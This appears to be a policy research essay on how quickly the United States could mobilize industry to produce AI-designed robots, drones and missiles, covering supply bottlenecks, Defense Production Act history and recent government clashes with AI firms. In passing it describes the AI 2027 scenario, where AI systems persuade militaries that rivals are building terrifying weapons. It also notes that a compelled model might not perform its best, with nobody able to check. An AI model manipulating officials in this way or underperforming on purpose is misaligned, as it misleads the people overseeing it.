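Most robot components are plentiful. The world makes about 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoid robots would use less than 0.1 percent of them. The tightest limit is the supply of reducers, precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement at a joint. If robot makers bought the entire world supply of one common type, planetary reducers, they could build about 500,000 humanoids or 750,000 four-legged robots a year. In 2025 they built about 16,000 humanoids and 81,000 four-legged robots. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least quadruple by 2030, and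 think a large demand shock could increase it 10- to 30-fold.

Drones have fewer of these problems. They need no reducers, and Ukraine showed that producers can start without purpose-built factories. Denain and Rivière think that if a shock came at the end of 2027, world production could rise from 16 million drones a year to between 100 and 200 million by the end of 2030 without hitting especially hard limits.

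These ceilings describe world supply, much of which the US military is not allowed to buy. In March 2026 the Pentagon chose 11 companies to supply small attack drones, all due within four and a half months. After more than five months, it had received 13,440 of the 22,320 drones it had ordered, and only three companies had finished delivering, according to Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*. Roblin says the likely cause is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that meet American rules against Chinese components. Drones from several companies had arrived but were still waiting for inspection.

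Ukraine makes about 500,000 such drones a month, largely from Chinese parts. The Pentagon's program will have ordered just under 200,000 in total by February 2027. Travis Metz, who runs the program, told Reuters that "it's much harder to get from zero to 200,000" than to expand afterward. The history of tanks only partly supports this. Tank output grew fastest at the start, but tank makers in 1940 could buy American steel and engines.

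### One robot in two factories

Suppose an AI system has finished the design of a four-legged robot that carries ammunition, and the government has just ordered 5,000 a month, or 60,000 a year. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb for factory space, the plant needs about 670,000 square feet. The government can put it in a closed car factory or on an empty site.

The conversion and construction times below start from Denain and Rivière's estimates of 8 months for the conversion and 24 months for the new plant. The other numbers, including every effect of the powers, are assumptions for illustration. Each entry shows how many months after the order a stage ends.

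| Stage | Retrofit, no powers | Retrofit, with powers | New plant, no powers | New plant, with powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site and permits settled | 2 | 1 | 12 | 2 |
| Building work finished | 10 | 8 | 36 | 22 |
| Last machine tools delivered | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| New supplier line for reducers and motors running | 20 | 14 | 20 | 14 |
| Robot tested and approved | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| First workers trained | 10 | 8 | 36 | 22 |
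| **Production starts** | **20** | **14** | **36** | **22** |
| **Full output** | **29** | **23** | **45** | **31** |

The stages overlap. Building work has to wait for the site and permits, but the government orders tools and parts on the first day, testing uses prototypes, and training ends when the building is ready. Production starts when the slowest of these stages is done, and reaching full output then takes nine months in every case. That is optimistic compared with Willow Run, which took 19 months.

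The converted factory can't raise production until it gets enough parts. The powers shorten that wait by six months because the government pays for the supplier's new production line and gives it priority for equipment. The new plant can't start until its building is finished, which the powers bring forward by 14 months, 10 from settling land and permits faster and 4 from faster construction. A larger cut may be possible, since wartime crews built the Oak Ridge and Hanford reactors in 9 and 13 months, but they worked under far fewer safety and environmental rules.

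The converted factory without any emergency powers reaches full output at about the same time as the new plant with all of them. Converting an existing factory may therefore save as much time as using the powers, at least for products that can be made in one.

The parts delay is partly a legal choice, because it depends on whether the government allows imports. The plant would use about 240,000 planetary reducers a year, roughly 8 percent of current world production. If imports were allowed and available at once, production in the converted factory could start in month 8 instead of month 14. Chinese firms are expanding fastest in this industry, but their deliveries could stop in a crisis. Japanese firms also make precision reducers, but American priority ratings don't apply abroad, so the government would have to outbid other buyers or ask the Japanese government for help.

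Even with domestic reducers, robots and drones would still need permanent magnets for their motors, and RUSI, a British defense think tank, calls China's dominance of those magnets the hardest bottleneck to fix. MP Materials' government-backed magnet factory is not due to open until 2028.

If the government wants 600,000 robots a year, the converted factory takes 23 months to reach 60,000 a year, and output must then grow tenfold. If output grows as fast as fighter plane production did during the war, the whole expansion takes about 4.2 years from the order, compared with about 6.3 years at the rate for artillery shells. If the government instead ordered ten plants on the first day, a shortage of reducers would delay them all, since 600,000 robots would need about 80 percent of the current world supply of the planetary type.

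### Why three shifts don't triple output

A factory that already makes the product can raise output by working longer hours. Cancian and colleagues measured how much this would help the Pentagon, using two production rates that military programs report in their budget documents. The first assumes a single eight-hour shift, five days a week, and the second is the most the factory could make with its existing or planned equipment.

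They calculated how long it would take to replace the military's whole inventory of each weapon. For example, the Army wants 639 Apache helicopters, and the factory can make 98 a year on one shift and 144 at most. If the factory needs a year to reach the higher rate, it builds 98 in that year and the other 541 at 144 a year, taking 4.8 years in total. On one shift, it would take 6.5 years.

Across 38 major programs, the average time fell from 13.8 years to 8.4. It would have fallen by about two-thirds if three shifts tripled output, but shortages of tooling and space limit the increase. Even these figures may be too optimistic, because some program offices seem to have simply multiplied their one-shift rate by three. According to Loidolt, a 1982 Pentagon exercise had already concluded that a six-month surge would add a negligible amount of output, because some components were slow to produce,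 special equipment was scarce and some parts had a single supplier.

Products that resemble civilian goods can be replaced faster. The average replacement time at the surge rate was 3.3 years for trucks and other wheeled vehicles, against 5.6 years for other programs. During the Iraq war, the Pentagon bought armored trucks from 12 manufacturers, gave the program top priority, set few requirements and tested the vehicles while factories were already building them. Based on this kind of overlap, the robot example assumes that officials can cut four months from testing. A drawback of the overlap was that the military ended up with dozens of variants to maintain.

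Recent orders also affect how much production rises. Loidolt compared four missiles that the United States sent to Ukraine and found that output rose most for those it had been buying steadily before 2022. Production of the newest Patriot interceptor doubled between 2022 and 2024. Production of the simpler Javelin anti-tank missile, whose line had been barely active, rose by 14 percent, although its maker wanted to double it. The four missiles are not a random sample, but the result makes sense because a working line has trained people, current suppliers and parts that are still on sale, which an emergency order can't create in a few months.

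### What AI could shorten further

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary engineers, managers and workers run the expansion, and they leave out robots that build other robots. Better AI could invalidate both assumptions.

Planning and factory design are the easiest steps for AI to speed up. An AI system could lay out the production line while it is still designing the robot, and draw up the machine tool orders before the contract is signed. It could also design around shortages, which would help most where parts are the main cause of delay. Denain and Rivière note that software has already let robots do precise work with simple grippers, so a robot with better control might need fewer or cheaper reducers. The Stinger's seeker needed new parts before production could resume, and AI could shorten that kind of redesign, though someone would still have to test the result.

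AI could help train new workers by coaching them through each step. In the robot example, this would not start production sooner, because the first workers are ready as soon as the building is, but it might well speed up the climb to full output. Automated inspection could also speed up that climb, and could clear finished drones that are waiting for approval. Robot labor would help a plant that lacks people for a night shift, but not one that lacks machines.

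Suppose AI redesigns the robot so that the supplier line is ready in month 10 instead of 14, and cuts the climb to full output from nine months to five. With emergency powers, the converted factory would then reach full output in month 15 instead of 23. AI would save eight months and the powers six. These savings are guesses. Faster factory planning alone would not change the date, because the plant would still be waiting for parts.

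### The case for much faster growth

Some researchers expect AI to raise production far more than this. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, describes a first stage in which AI directs human workers. It multiplies three gains to estimate that physical output would rise about tenfold. Coaching would make the average worker about twice as productive, better management would make firms about three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as AI took over office jobs.

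In the next stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots. US manufacturing uses physical capital worth about twice its yearly output, so at today's productivity it would take roughly two years to produce that much capital. AI management and plants that run all night could cut this to about one year.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reaches a similar figure from input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. To grow, a car factory needs steel, the steel mill needs electricity, and the power station needs turbines. Using American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, Binder calculated that if robots did all the work and the economy put its output into more machines, the whole system would double about every year, or in well under two years once construction time is included. This growth requires no new science. Today the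 supply of workers limits how many machines are worth building, and robots would remove that limit.

Both arguments assume that AI can do far more physical work than it does now. Binder's applies only once AI can match people at essentially all cognitive work and robots can do the rest. Even then, Binder expects the first doubling of overall production to take several years, because today's economy makes few of the machine tools that build other machines. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Binder writes that a two-year head start in a doubling economy means four times the production, but a country would gain that advantage only after this slower first period.

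Forethought's tenfold gain could come sooner because it needs no robots, but the surge data give a reason to doubt its size. A second or third shift adds workers without adding machines, and the Apache factory could raise output by only 47 percent. Doubling the number of manual workers would meet the same limit until someone built more tools. The most productive firms may also owe part of their lead to better equipment, which advice from an AI cannot provide. The estimate for management is more plausible because a good planner with current data could prevent some of the hoarding and stoppages that hurt American factories in the Second World War.

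Forethought also accepts that expanding faster costs more. Doubling the number of robots in five months would require building new factories in weeks instead of one to two years.

An early robot boom might slow a weapons program. Binder expects investors to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, so a missile plant would wait longer and pay more for both. Priority ratings would then be more useful than they are today.

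### Modern weapons are harder to build

The weapons of the 1940s were simpler than today's. Cancian and colleagues contrast the 4,000 B-29 bombers that American factories built in three years with the 440 F-35 fighters delivered by 2019. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because nobody was trying to build F-35s at wartime speed. They also note that a modern aircraft carrier is three times as large as a wartime one and takes four times as long to build. Building time relative to size has therefore risen by only about a third.

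The most advanced missiles take 25 to 51 months to manufacture, according to CSIS. Its *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* breaks down the wait for the JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile. The Pentagon needs about 6 months to sign a contract after Congress provides the money, the first missile arrives 36 months later, and the rest of the batch takes another 11 months.

Some of the 36 months is spent waiting in a queue, which grows when orders exceed capacity or when allies' missiles come first. The President can put American orders ahead of allies' orders, though this would strain relations somewhat. The remaining time is mostly spent making and assembling rocket motors, seekers and other parts. AI could redesign those parts, but each new version would need firing trials, and a mistake in a rocket motor can destroy the aircraft that carries it.

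Designers can avoid some of this by accepting lower performance. The Pentagon reached an agreement for a cheap ground-launched cruise missile in May 2026 and expects the first 1,000 in 2027, while a Tomahawk ordered now takes 34 months to arrive. The Pentagon's $55,000 LUCAS attack drone, copied from an Iranian model, went from concept to development in 18 months. An AI system told to design the best possible missile may choose a seeker that only one company can make. If asked instead for the best missile that existing suppliers could build 10,000 of within two years, it would probably choose ordinary motors and commercial chips, and accept a shorter range.

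## Whether an AI lead in peacetime would bring these powers into use

A converted factory might take 23 months to reach full output, counting from when someone places the order. Governments took control of production in 1917, 1940, 1950 and 2022 because of a war or the danger of one, and in 2020 because of an epidemic. A government whose firms had just pulled ahead in AI might face no such threat. It would have an opportunity, and it is hard to find a case of a government using compulsory production powers on a large scale to exploit an opportunity.

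In peacetime, a government leading in AI seems most likely to make limited use of these powers, by funding some factories, giving some weapons priority and pressuring individual AI companies. It would probably mobilize on the scale of the 1940s only if a rival frightened it.

### From crisis to working control

| Crisis | Start | Main legal authority | Working control | Time from start to control |
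|---|---|---|---|---|
| First World War (US) | April 6, 1917 | 1916 law on compulsory orders, already in force | March 4, 1918: Baruch takes charge of priorities | 11 months |
| Second World War (US) | May 1940: Germany attacks western Europe | Priorities laws of 1940 and 1941 | January 16, 1942: War Production Board | 20 months |
| Korean War (US) | June 25, 1950 | September 8, 1950: Defense Production Act (DPA) | July 1951: Controlled Materials Plan returns | 12 months |
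| COVID-19 (US) | January 29, 2020: White House task force | DPA, already in force | April 8, 2020: ventilator contract | 10 weeks |
| War in Ukraine (Russia) | February 24, 2022 | July 14, 2022: special economic measures | October 21, 2022: Coordination Council | 8 months |

The United States enacted the DPA 75 days after North Korea invaded the South, and Russia enacted its special economic measures about 140 days after invading Ukraine. In both cases, it took months more to get working controls in place. When the crises of 1917 and 2020 began, the United States could already compel a firm to fill an order, so most of the delay came from deciding how to use that power and whom to put in charge.

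The last column uses "working control" to mean different things. In 1918 it meant that one man could rank orders across the economy, while in 2020 it meant a single contract for ventilators. The ten-week figure therefore makes the DPA look faster than it was.

The period before Pearl Harbor is the closest precedent for a peacetime buildout. From May 1940 the United States was preparing for a war it had not joined, and President Roosevelt tried one weak agency after another. Forty days after the Japanese attack, he created the War Production Board. He already had the power to put military orders first, so the attack mainly changed how much authority he was willing to give one official.

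An AI lead would also lack a clear starting date. Everyone can see an army cross a border, but an AI lead shows up in test results, sometimes for unreleased models, and experts may disagree about its size. Before anyone drafted an order, the President would have to believe that the lead was real and could produce better weapons. Reaching that conclusion could take longer than any of the legal steps in the table.

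### A lead without a mobilization

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no rival had one until the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. That military lead did not start a mobilization in those four years, which suggests that a lead alone is not enough to start one.

Instead, the government sent most of its troops home, cut military spending sharply and let most of its wartime controls over industry expire. It kept making atomic bombs, but slowly at first. Congress responded to the lead by tightening control over the technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put the bomb's nuclear materials and the plants that made them under government ownership. It also restricted the sharing of secrets, even with Britain, which had helped develop the bomb.

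Congress created one important new power over industry during the American nuclear monopoly, the power to seize plants under the Selective Service Act of June 1948. By then Communists had taken over Czechoslovakia, and the Soviet Union was closing the land routes to West Berlin. Fear of Soviet moves in Europe explains the timing much better than the American lead does.

The end of the American nuclear monopoly led to a plan for rearmament, but the money came only after the Korean War began. In early 1950, after the Soviet atomic test and the Communist victory in China, President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. In April, officials led by Paul Nitze of the State Department gave him NSC-68, a secret paper that called for rapid rearmament. Truman asked what it would cost and held off approving it. North Korea invaded the South in June. Truman approved the policy in September, and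 military spending more than tripled by 1953.

The American nuclear monopoly is only one case, and it differs from an AI lead in three important ways. Americans had just finished a world war and wanted their factories to make cars again. Many officials expected the monopoly to last well beyond 1949, so they saw little need to hurry. A few atomic bombs also seemed to reduce the need for other weapons, while an AI that designs better missiles gives a country little military advantage until factories build them. An AI lead could therefore create more pressure to produce, but the nuclear case still counts against the idea that a lead creates this pressure by itself.

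### Four episodes involving AI firms

Since 2023, US officials have used, threatened, cited or reportedly considered the DPA in at least four episodes involving AI.

In 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required AI companies to report on their training of new models, their safety test results and their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It relied on Title VII of the DPA, which lets the government collect information from firms. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, called parts of the order a significant overreach, arguing that earlier presidents had used the act for tangible supply and production crises, while Biden was using it to regulate. The order is no longer in force.

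Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of the company's AI model, Claude, for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days. On February 24, he threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act if Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not accept the Pentagon's terms by February 27.

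Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands that Hegseth could have made. The first was for the same model without the contract's restrictions. The government could argue that this is an existing product on new terms, and cite its power to allocate services on whatever conditions it considers necessary. Anthropic could answer that it doesn't sell such a service to anyone. The second was for Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in limits. That looks much more like a demand for a new product, and it might also violate the company's freedom of speech.

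Hegseth ordered neither. On February 27 he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which can exclude a company from defense contracts, and President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System*, pointed out that the government had treated Claude as both indispensable and dangerous in the same week.

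Their prediction about the courts was half right. In August a California judge called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But in September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted 2 to 1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different rule, so the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

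On September 13, 2026, Trump played down the need for checks on AI and said he did not want to cede the country's edge to China (PBS News, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Later that week he said that the DPA and existing national security laws already let the government deal with threats from AI. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports experts' warning that nobody has tested these laws against the most advanced models. Trump also promised in a post not to "hinder or stifle the Growth of this incredible Industry" (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*).

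In November 2026, the Washington Post reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the DPA to pressure the chip designer Nvidia into taking back Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The act does not let a president choose a company's managers, but an official told the newspaper that the act could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*.

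The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). Nvidia's board did reinstate Huang, after Trump contacted the directors and Vice President Vance assured them the administration did not consider Huang a security threat.

Even if the Post's report is right, the government did not issue an order under Title I in any of the four episodes. It used the act only once, to collect information. A threat can still influence a company, which has to consider the cost of a lawsuit and of an angry customer, but Anthropic refused anyway. Nvidia's board gave in, but the President's personal involvement is enough to explain that.

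### Controlling a model and ordering a weapon

In these episodes, officials wanted information about models, different terms for using one, a way to deal with dangerous AI and, reportedly, the return of an executive. None of the episodes was about mass-producing weapons. A government could become deeply involved in AI without ordering more weapons, much as the United States took ownership of its nuclear plants in 1946 while shrinking its armed forces.

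Some of this involvement has no clear basis in statute. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who describes the government's current influence over AI companies as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". The government could use licensing to control who may use a model, but licensing would not produce hardware such as rocket motors.

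The legal risks also differ. An order for Claude without its restrictions could be challenged as a demand for a new product. An order for a new missile from an established missile maker is close to what the DPA has covered since 1950, even if an AI designed the missile. Anthropic's success in California is therefore weak evidence of how a court would treat the missile order.

The two kinds of control would overlap if the company with the best model refused to let it design weapons. The government might then try to compel the design work before there was anything to build. Rozenshtein notes that the DPA's definition of services includes developing a critical technology item, which would help the government in court. But a design project needs engineers who want it to succeed, and a judge can't easily check whether a model is performing as well as it can or whether its makers are doing their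 best. The Pentagon would probably prefer a willing company with a slightly weaker model.

### Reasons to expect wide use

The DPA does not require a war, and presidents have interpreted national defense broadly. Biden used the act to address a shortage of fire hoses during the 2021 California wildfires and to increase the supply of baby formula in 2022. Trump issued five determinations on energy on April 20, 2026, according to Columbia Law School's *President Trump Invokes War Powers, Issues Determinations on Energy Grid*.

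One of the five covers large-scale energy infrastructure. In the Federal Register's *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* (2026), Trump found that even "site acquisition and preparation" and "permitting" are essential to the national defense. He blamed the shortage on "financing risks, regulatory delays, and market barriers" and relied on an energy emergency he had declared in January 2025. Officials could write a similar document for an AI-designed missile in days, and it would require a less strained reading of the act, because weapons are the act's original subject.

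A determination, however, falls far short of a mobilization. The energy determinations let the Department of Energy offer money, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* that they do not directly require companies to do anything.

Leaders can also believe that a rival is about to take away their lead. Trump's comment about China's ambitions in AI shows how this might happen. If the President believed that China would catch up within a year, protecting the lead could feel almost as urgent as responding to a threat.

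Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and orders an AI-designed robot on the day the design is finished. The converted factory reaches full output in month 23, 11 months after China can design the same robot. If officials first spend ten weeks deciding, as they did in 2020, the gap grows to more than 13 months. A government that wants to benefit from its lead therefore has good reason to order early. China would also need time to build a factory, so the United States could keep a head start in production after losing its lead in design.

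But a cautious official could see the same timetable as a reason to wait. If AI keeps improving, a better robot will be available long before the factory reaches full output. Ford's experience at Willow Run showed how much design changes can slow a production line.

### Reasons to expect little use

A leading country may feel safe and see no need for emergency powers. The president's September promises not to hold back the AI industry suggest that measures such as steel rationing were not imminent. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29 the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry, and that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

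Willing firms also make compulsion unnecessary. Ford wanted to build bombers in 1941, and General Motors was already negotiating over ventilators before Trump invoked the DPA. In 2026 OpenAI announced a contract for classified military work the day after Hegseth's action against Anthropic. OpenAI claimed to have kept similar limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, though Endrias and Rozenshtein say the published wording may be weaker than the company suggests. Missile makers have even less reason to refuse, since selling weapons is their business. They mostly want long contracts and money for new production lines, which Congress can provide without compulsion.

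This argument is weaker for suppliers that serve several industries. A company that makes gearboxes for civilian robots might prefer its regular customers to a military order that could end in two years. In that case, the government could use a priority rating with little publicity.

Courts could slow unusual orders, such as one requiring a lawnmower company to build missiles. Congress could do more. If the government used the DPA aggressively in peacetime, Congress might let most of it expire. After the threat against Anthropic, Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act as a weapon against American companies would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026). Warren had helped to renew the act only months earlier.

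Voters have already resisted one kind of AI construction, data centers. On November 3, 2026, they sided against them in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in 10 states, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers*. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

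A robot factory might be more popular, because it would employ far more people than a data center of the same size. An explosives plant might be less popular. The votes are better evidence of where a government can build than of whether it can, since it could still build on a military base. But members of Congress notice such results, and they would have to vote for any new waiver of environmental law.

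### What *AI 2027* assumes about the law

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which AI systems overtake human experts during 2027 and then direct a huge industrial expansion. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. The US government helps OpenBrain in two main ways, one of which has much stronger support in existing law than the other.

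In the scenario, the White House prepares in August 2027 to use the DPA if the American lead is in danger. It would take data centers from the trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent. In one of the scenario's two endings, the President uses the act to effectively shut down the AI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, according to a passage quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027*, a LessWrong post.

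The present act is a poor basis for the plan. Its power to requisition property lapsed in 1953. Title I still lets the President allocate "materials, services, and facilities", so his lawyers could argue that he may decide who uses a data center. That would be a very bold use of a power that has hardly been used since the Korean War, and it would not clearly allow him to transfer ownership. Congress could restore the old power, but the trailing companies would have time to lobby against it. The scenario acknowledges in a footnote that resistance from the companies would make the plan a political and legal nightmare, and suggests that the government might buy the executives off.

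In the scenario, the industrial buildout comes in 2028, when the United States and China create special economic zones for factories and laboratories. AI acts as central planner in the zones, and both governments waive red tape. The scenario compares this to the conversion of factories in the Second World War, but predicts it will go faster because superintelligent AI manages it. By the end of the year, the zones make a million robots a month.

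Most of this would need little compulsion. Investors provide trillions of dollars, so the government does not have to pay for the factories. Very high salaries attract the workers, whom the government has no power to assign to jobs. The main legal gap is the waiver, because a president can't suspend environmental and state laws throughout a zone just by declaring one. Congress would have to pass a law for factories similar to the one for the border wall. Even with the border wall law, the government struggled with land, contracts and protests.

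*Special Compute Zones*, from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes a more modest proposal for the real world. The government would speed up permits and help finance power plants for large AI data centers, and in return AI companies would commit to better security. The zones could go on federal land, where local governments have less control, or at old coal plants that already have grid connections. The plan would shorten reviews without abolishing them, and a Congress that disliked data centers might still pass it if the alternative were building them in members' towns.

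The scenario also depends on fear to start the buildout. The United States is ahead in 2028, but its AI persuades the military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while China's AI makes the same argument in Beijing about the United States. *AI 2027* is therefore weak support for the view that a lead alone would bring emergency powers into use.

### Whether an authoritarian state would move faster

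An authoritarian government might industrialize faster with AI because it can overrule landowners, courts and local voters. China's 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law allows the Standing Committee of its legislature to order a full or partial mobilization when the country's sovereignty, unity, territory or security is under threat. The state can then requisition civilian property, with compensation, and call on adults for support work. In peacetime the law provides for reserves of strategic materials and for plans to switch designated firms to military production.

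The Chinese law is formally harder to invoke than Title I of the American act, because it requires a threat and Title I does not. But China's leadership decides what counts as a threat, and no independent court is likely to overrule it. The leadership can also give orders to state-owned firms without declaring a mobilization. The law is good evidence that China has prepared for a war economy, but much weaker evidence of how quickly it could build one, since China has not tested the law in a national mobilization.

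The historical record does not show that authoritarian states pass such laws faster. In 1940 Britain took a single day to give its government power over every worker in the country, while Russia took 140 days to enact narrower measures in 2022. An authoritarian state's advantage would come later, when a project meets opposition. Russian firms had little chance of defeating an order in court, and a Chinese town can't vote down a factory. Chinese builders are also very fast, but much of their speed comes from practice and nearby suppliers, which another country would not gain by changing its political system.

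Central control can't make up for missing supplies either. In *AI 2027*, China brings nearly half of its AI computing power under one organization in 2026 and sends more than 80 percent of its new chips to a single zone beside a nuclear power plant. A year later it still has 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, compared with 70 percent for American companies.

China centralizes in the scenario because it is behind. This seems realistic, since the Manhattan Project also grew out of the fear that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The country that trails in AI may therefore mobilize first, perhaps by building large numbers of ordinary weapons to make up for worse designs. This buildup would then threaten the leading country and give it a reason to respond. This is probably the most plausible way for an AI lead to bring emergency powers into wide use.

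### Piecemeal use and the signs to watch for

Recent American behavior falls between mass mobilization and restraint. Trump's June 2026 memorandum on munitions cited "long-lead dependencies" among other problems, and the most serious shortages were in rocket motors, igniters and guidance systems, according to The Jerusalem Post. Yet the memorandum authorized nothing stronger than voluntary agreements. If a shortage after a war led only to that, an AI lead in peacetime would probably prompt a similar or weaker response.

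Using these powers piecemeal could still help. A grant for a second rocket motor line, a priority rating for machine tools and a site on a military base would together remove much of the avoidable delay for one missile. The same measures would do little for a program that needed hundreds of factories at once, because the projects would compete for the same parts and workers.

| View | Signs that would support it |
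|---|---|
| Wide use | The President signs a determination that covers AI-designed weapons as a class, without a war. Congress provides several years of money at once or creates factory zones with broad waivers. Officials order production lines before testing ends. |
| Little use | AI-designed weapons go through the ordinary budget and ordinary contracts. Congress lets the DPA lapse again, and the Pentagon is slow to ask for it back. Firms expand with private money. |
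| Piecemeal use | The President signs separate determinations for motors, magnets or other parts. Competing firms sign more voluntary agreements. Officials threaten single companies, then settle. |

Congress is due to decide by December 11 whether to renew the DPA, and its decision may be an early sign of how these powers would be used. Another short extension would be consistent with piecemeal use, but it would be weak evidence because Congress extends many laws this way.

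A large Chinese program to build AI-designed weapons would be stronger evidence than any American document that the United States would use these powers widely. New controls on who may train or use AI models would be much weaker evidence, even if they were strict and relied on the DPA, because the government could impose them without ordering anything from a factory.
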